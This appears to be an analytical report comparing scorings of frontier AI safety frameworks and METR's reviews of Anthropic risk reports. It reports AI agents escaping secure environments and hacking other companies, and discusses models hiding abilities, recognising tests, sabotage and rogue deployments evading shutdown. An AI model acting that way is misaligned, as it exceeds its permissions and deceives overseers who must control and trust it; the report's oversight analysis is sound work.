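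A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on a criterion. It scores 0 if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 10 per cent if the framework barely acknowledges it, and 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than "we may consider". On a few criteria, a company can make up for its own weak evidence by having outsiders verify its safeguards.

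Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had on each criterion, so most companies could promise much more by adopting provisions that already exist.

That figure was highest for governance, at 75 per cent, and lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39 per cent. According to SaferAI, this is because companies can copy risk committees and internal auditors from banks, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. Companies therefore have less excuse for scoring low on governance than on risk analysis.

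### How OpenAI scored 16 per cent on risk tolerance

Setting a risk tolerance counts for 35 per cent of the risk analysis category, which makes it worth 8.75 points out of 100 overall. OpenAI's April 2025 framework earned 16 per cent of the marks for it:

| Criterion | Share of the tolerance marks | OpenAI's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the most risk the company would accept, for every kind of danger | 26.7% | 50% | 13.3% |
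| Attaches probabilities to these descriptions | 26.7% | 10% | 2.7% |
| States both severity and probability in numbers | 26.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Consults the public or regulators about the limit | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Justifies accepting more risk than other industries do | 10% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI got half marks on the first criterion because it describes disasters that it implicitly treats as unacceptable, and because it defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition gives a rough severity, but OpenAI doesn't state how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped.

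To get full marks for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI would have to state a limit for every kind of danger, for example a yearly chance of at most one in 100,000 that its models help to cause an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would also need a structured way of asking the public about the limit, and conditions under which it had to consult regulators. If it allowed more risk than the nuclear or aviation industries do, it would have to justify this, perhaps with a cost-benefit analysis. Doing all this would raise its total score from 33 to about 40 per cent. The highest score any company received for setting a tolerance was Meta's 22 per cent.

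But the size of the limit hardly affects the score. If OpenAI chose a yearly chance of one in ten instead of one in 100,000 and gave no justification, it would lose only the points for the last row of the table, less than one out of 100. It might even gain points under another criterion, which rewards a company for showing that its safeguards keep the risk below its own tolerance, since a looser tolerance is easier to meet. SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a commitment is present, and that a company could score well with badly chosen thresholds. The score therefore gives an assessor little evidence about whether a company's tolerance is acceptable, beyond the fact that it has set one.

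The ranking also depends on how the categories are weighted. If governance counted half as much as each of the other categories, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by 33 per cent to 32. If governance didn't count at all, G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. This doesn't show that SaferAI chose the weights to favour G42, but an assessor should try other weights before relying on the ranking.

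### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on their safety work in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven reviewers (six academics and the head of a campaign group) then graded each company from A to F in each domain. They considered 37 indicators across the domains and decided for themselves how to weight them. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

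The Institute's grades appear here beside SaferAI's scores. SaferAI didn't score four of these companies, and it scored seven that the index leaves out.

| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | – |
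| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | – |
| Mistral | F | F | – |

The two rankings are almost the same for the five companies that appear in both, with only Google DeepMind and Meta changing places. The scores themselves are much harder to compare, because a reader would probably think a B− quite good and 34 per cent very poor. Some of the difference may come from the documents, since SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy and the index reviewers had evidence from 2026. But SaferAI also measured companies against a standard that it calls aspirational.

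In its table, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Institute explains that these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek, which is also Chinese and has no framework either, received an F.

Other graders disagree more. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. That gap may only reflect what each group chose to measure. Nobody seems to have tested whether graders who use the same criteria agree. SaferAI's researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably removed mistakes but also hid how much they had disagreed at first. In the index, an average of C could come from seven Cs, or from three As, a C and three Fs. Alaga and colleagues suggest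 reporting the variation between graders. A better test would be for two teams to score the same framework separately and publish both sets of scores.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

In their 2025 essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks and argued that companies list the dangers they can foresee and then behave as if the list were complete. Graders can miss this objection when they go through a framework item by item. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but it gives only its authors' own views.

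Suppose a company reduces the risk from each of ten known dangers to one in a million a year, while the risk from dangers nobody has thought of adds up to one in 1,000 a year. A grader who checked the safeguards against each known danger could give the company excellent marks, even though those dangers would make up only about 1 per cent of the remaining risk.

Later versions of the frameworks have met some of the essay's points and not others.

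The essay criticised Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that nobody understood the danger well enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes harmful manipulation, but only with an exploratory threshold.

Collman and colleagues also complained that companies assume a model lacks an ability if it does badly on a test, although the model may have hidden it. OpenAI has partly dealt with this since the 2023 framework that the essay examined. The April 2025 version lists hidden abilities as a danger to study, and SaferAI gave that version 90 per cent for its methods of drawing out what a model can do.

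Companies have done much less about unknown dangers. SaferAI gave none of the 12 companies more than 10 per cent for looking for new kinds of risk before release. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a team effort to find such risks, but the later version does not. Meta does somewhat better after release, when it holds exercises to find new threats and may add them to its risk assessments.

The essay's main demand was that companies state how much risk they would accept and estimate how much remains. xAI has since added test scores, but these don't measure harm. Anthropic's risk reports now describe the remaining risk, though in words such as "very low". None of the 12 frameworks SaferAI scored states a risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability.

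Collman and colleagues, like SaferAI, want companies to publish even rough figures for unknown dangers, though companies could reply that any such figure would be a guess. Publishing one seems reasonable for a company that already claims its total risk is low, since that claim implies some view about the dangers it hasn't identified. Collman and colleagues also include a risk tolerance in their own standard. They would stop any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, but a company with high hopes for its products could use that rule to justify a great deal of risk.

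### Do better scores mean lower risk?

Nobody has shown that companies with higher-scoring frameworks are safer in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from both companies got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. When SaferAI ranked Anthropic's framework first in December 2025, Anthropic's weapons filters had been off on its contractor platforms for months.

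These incidents don't show that good frameworks are useless. Anthropic and OpenAI also have some of the most capable models, so they have more opportunities to cause harm than a company like Cohere, and might have had worse incidents with weaker frameworks. To separate the effect of a framework from the effect of model capability, a researcher would have to compare companies with similar models, or follow one company before and after it changed its framework. There are too few companies and too few public incident reports to do this well.

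Another reason for caution is SaferAI's finding that, on 16 of its 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. The companies outside the five may have better ideas, but they may also find it easy to promise strict measures for dangerous models that they don't expect to build soon.

A framework's text can also make a company look worse than it is. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and the index reviewers recommended that it reverse this. Nine months later, the company delayed training its next model even without the pledge. Scoring the framework is still useful because outsiders can know from a pledge what the company will do, whereas a voluntary delay depends on its leaders' judgment at the time.

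### Checking practice against the text

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Anthropic and G42 have committed to compliance reviews. Anthropic's 2025 policy limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that staff had tested the safeguards and written the required report without judging whether the safeguards were strong enough.

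Such a review can still reveal failures that scoring can't. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anyone outside the company could notice that, but a reviewer would need access to a company's systems to find a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. That gap would be a breach only if the framework promised filters on those platforms.

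Because a developer can follow a weak framework perfectly, compliance reviews alone give companies a reason to promise less. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated" as it learned more about the threats. In the September version, it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Never updating the safety case would have broken the first promise but not the second, so the change made it easier to pass a compliance review. The change also lowered the company's score from SaferAI, which penalises discretionary language. An assessor who scores the framework's text before checking the company's practice can notice when a company has improved its compliance record by weakening its promises.

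## What outside reviewers of AI risk reports have ruled

Scores and compliance reviews both start from what a company has promised. METR has instead reviewed Anthropic's claims about how much risk its models pose. It published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as a report on four companies.

### From preset safeguards to written arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's capability thresholds triggered preset AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own list of safeguards. A reviewer could compare that list with what the company had done.

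Version 3 of the policy, adopted that month, puts more weight on risk reports, in which Anthropic has to argue how large the risks from its current models are. A reviewer has to judge whether the argument works. The argument can be long. The second report, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report. The commentator Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed two of the report's chapters anyway, under agreements with Anthropic.

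Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so readers have good reason to study the evaluators' arguments as well as their verdicts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators need expertise in testing the most capable models, including how tests can mislead. They also need independence, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

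### How METR grades an argument

METR picks out the main claims in a risk report and rates each in three ways. For adequacy of information, it asks whether the company has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. For analytical rigour, it asks whether the reasoning supports the claim. Finally, it says whether it agrees with the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

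It also grades each problem it finds:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is severe enough that it probably does affect the key conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby would treat a claim as unsupported while any defeater remains open. METR is less strict and can agree with a conclusion while a significant issue remains open. Its grades also depend on what it believes in the end, so if a company argues badly for something METR has other reasons to believe, METR grades the faults in the argument as significant at most.

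### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (28 October 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a back door in code for a future model to use. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

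METR read the unredacted drafts and an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and interviewed key employees. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the material behind it.

METR agreed with the conclusion. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's view that the model's written reasoning was a good place to look for bad intentions. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on such intentions "instinctively", without writing them down, at least when the reasoning involved was simple. It considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

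Anthropic fixed some of the problems in its report while METR was reviewing it. Partly for this reason, the number of issues listed in METR's review fell from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to three and nine in the final version. The fixes were a good result, but they mean that the number of published issues doesn't show how sound Anthropic's original argument was. In 2026 METR began publishing a review of the original report alongside a review of the corrected one, and it recommends that readers use the review of the original.

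METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers the same danger in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the claim but raised two major objections.

The first was that Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Other testing had found some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, so METR suspected there was more. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model very probably couldn't hide bad aims from such an assessment.

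The second was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR didn't trust to catch worrying new abilities.

Access to private information matters because it can change a reviewer's assessment. Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on the model's skill at covert side tasks had methodological faults, so the model was probably less skilled than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

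METR also proposed adding the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. If one were, Anthropic's argument about sabotage inside other companies would be much weaker. METR said it was more confident overall because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of 16 employees

In May 2026 METR published its review of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The worry in this chapter is that AI might take over research and development, above all in AI itself, and that progress might then become too fast to control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out Anthropic's case, which has three steps:

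1. Claude Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research and isn't very close to doing so.
2. AI research works as an early proxy for other fields, so if the model can't automate AI research, it probably can't automate dangerous research elsewhere either.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic was short of evidence for the first step because Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that it could no longer use them to find the model's limits. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

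That answer covers everything from impossible to almost even odds. If all 16 employees had thought the model had a 30 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, each would have picked that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody expected the model to reach it. METR counted the small sample as a minor issue and the wide answer as a significant one, which seems right, because a survey of 1,600 people with the same choices would have left the same range. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

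Five of the 16 didn't choose the sceptical answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. People may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when someone from the company asks them to explain a worrying one, and Anthropic hadn't asked the other 11 to explain their answers.

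One of the five never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

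The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. It was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The title suggests that Anthropic designed the survey for its older policy, under which it had to decide whether a model needed the next level of safeguards. An answer of "probably not" might be some use for that yes-or-no decision, but it is much weaker support for a claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low.

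METR's doubt also came from its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which had left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

The other two steps also had gaps. METR thought the second step was probably true, but Anthropic hadn't given an argument for it, such as a comparison of AI and expert performance in different sciences. The third step didn't account for partial automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

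METR's ratings of the main claims look odd at first sight:

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't automate research in key fields and isn't close | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

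METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it wasn't sure that the first claim justified calling the risk low. It based its agreement on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of work, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion and might have graded some of the issues as critical.

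The outside evidence that Opus 4.6 cannot do a researcher's job is fairly strong, because many of its users would have had reason to find out and say so if it could. Months without reports of a problem would be much weaker evidence against sabotage, which a model might try to conceal, or against an attack that is likely only once in a century.

But months of public use can't justify the decision to release a model, because that evidence doesn't exist until after the release. An assessor should therefore report separately on whether the company's argument was good enough when the company relied on it and whether its conclusion seems true now. In this case, the argument wasn't good enough, but the conclusion seemed true. A finding that the conclusion seems true also goes out of date quickly. METR's verdict covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

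METR didn't review the February report's two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, so nobody could have learned from its verdict on automated research that Anthropic's weapons filters were off on the contractor platforms. Somebody who heard that METR had "reviewed the risk report" might easily have assumed that the review covered those chapters.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In May, METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers a single danger, "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

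METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment. The agents didn't have the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to shut it down, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

This wording is more useful to an assessor than "low" because it specifies an event, how far the agents could get, and the date of the finding. A company that knows its agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment also knows roughly what its monitoring has to catch. But METR gave no probability that any of this would happen.

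METR acknowledged that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damning draft and withdrawn, the published report would look the same. METR also let companies remove private details, and mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

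METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust the report's claims without drawing conclusions from its omissions.

### The August report and the misalignment chapter

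In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

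A review of this kind can test whether the argument is coherent but can do little to check its facts. In March, METR had learned of the faulty experiment only because it could question Anthropic. A reviewer who has only the report must take its experiments largely on trust.

### Low risk, with the warning threshold perhaps crossed

The review of 5 November rested on far more evidence. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

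METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The two findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a model crosses it before the risk becomes high. The main effect of crossing it is on what the company must do next. In February, for example, Anthropic said that if it became less confident that its model couldn't automate research, it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive. A company that wrongly reports that its model is just below the threshold may put off such work.

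Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

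METR made its own estimate in a longer companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

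METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The same share would give about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end. This range extends well below and above two, so "plausibly crossed" is a fair description and "not yet" was too confident. Under the rule that Raman and colleagues propose for uncertain measurements, Anthropic would have needed better evidence to say it was below the threshold.

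Even people at METR read the evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and from Anthropic's policy that AI had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The reviewer's access mattered here because someone with only the public report would have read "not yet" and could not have known that the company itself had doubts.

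### How low is "very low"?

METR's verdicts are less conclusive than they seem, because none of them defines "low" or "very low" numerically. METR objected to a survey answer that covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent, yet "very low" has no stated upper limit.

The difference between "very low" and "low" seems to matter a great deal in some places and not at all in others. The blog post on the August report presents Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" on misalignment as one of the main changes since February. But in its 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low, then wrote in its summary that it and Anthropic agreed the risk was "low". Similarly, Anthropic's February chapter on automated research called the risk "low for the time being", but METR reviewed and accepted the claim that it was very low. Whether the rating for automated research changed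 between February and August therefore depends on which sentence the reader starts from.

Anthropic and METR could also both sign a sentence containing "very low" with estimates a hundred times apart. The vagueness grows when an argument combines several such phrases. One claim in Anthropic's August report is that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment of this pervasive kind is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Consider two readers who accept both claims:

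| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" | 75% | 50% |
| Misalignment exists and nothing stops the harm | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40 |

The second reader's result is 100 times the first's, although neither has stretched the words very far. (Both results are too high as estimates of catastrophe, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic.)

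Anthropic and METR could reply that any number would be a guess and that people would take it too seriously. That worry is fair for a single figure, but less so for a range. A reviewer could ask the company for the highest yearly probability it would still call "very low", and publish the answer next to the reviewer's own. Nobody would first have to decide how much risk society should tolerate. If the two answers differed by a factor of 100, readers would at least know that the agreement was partly just about wording.

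### Vetoes and redactions

A reviewer's findings help the public only if the reviewer can publish them. METR's agreements have changed quickly in this respect:

| Publication | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of May 2026 | Veto the whole review or redact sensitive information | Nothing |
| METR's report on four companies | Withdraw without notice before approving the use of its information, or redact that information | Some supporting details |
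| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October | Veto the whole review or redact any part | Nothing |
| METR's assessment of 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic did not veto either review in the table. Knowing that a company has a veto can still affect a reviewer, and outsiders normally can't tell when a company has blocked a review. In the spring, Anthropic reduced the second problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. The silent exit in the four-company report did not include this safeguard.

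Redactions have become the bigger problem as access has grown. In March the sabotage report had only five, mostly to protect intellectual property. METR had read the redacted passages and could tell the public that they hadn't influenced its conclusions much. In November METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

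That is a reasonable motive, particularly for a company that says AI is advancing too quickly. It also protects Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell how much each consideration mattered. METR was allowed to say that important evidence was missing, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It couldn't always describe the missing evidence clearly, because sometimes even a description would have revealed the secret.

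The public can therefore check the calculation from test scores, but not the evidence METR found most persuasive. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full assessment. Congress could examine secret evidence without giving it to competitors, and unlike METR, it would have the authority to decide whether the risk was tolerable.

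### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their findings without a veto from the company, though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive ones.

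Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this step in September and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has to leave if the invitation ends. Gyges also argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money.

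Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make Anthropic fix anything, and METR has said that the need for good relations affected how it ran the four-company report. But it goes too far to say that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate while the company could still have vetoed the review. In November it told the public that the company had probably understated how close it was to its own threshold. Both findings gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had, though neither forced Anthropic to act.

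Evaluators need a good method however much access they have. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, an AI company in early talks with Anthropic about evaluating its models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would also help with redaction, because a second evaluator with the same access could rerun them and say publicly whether the results held up, even if neither could publish the data.
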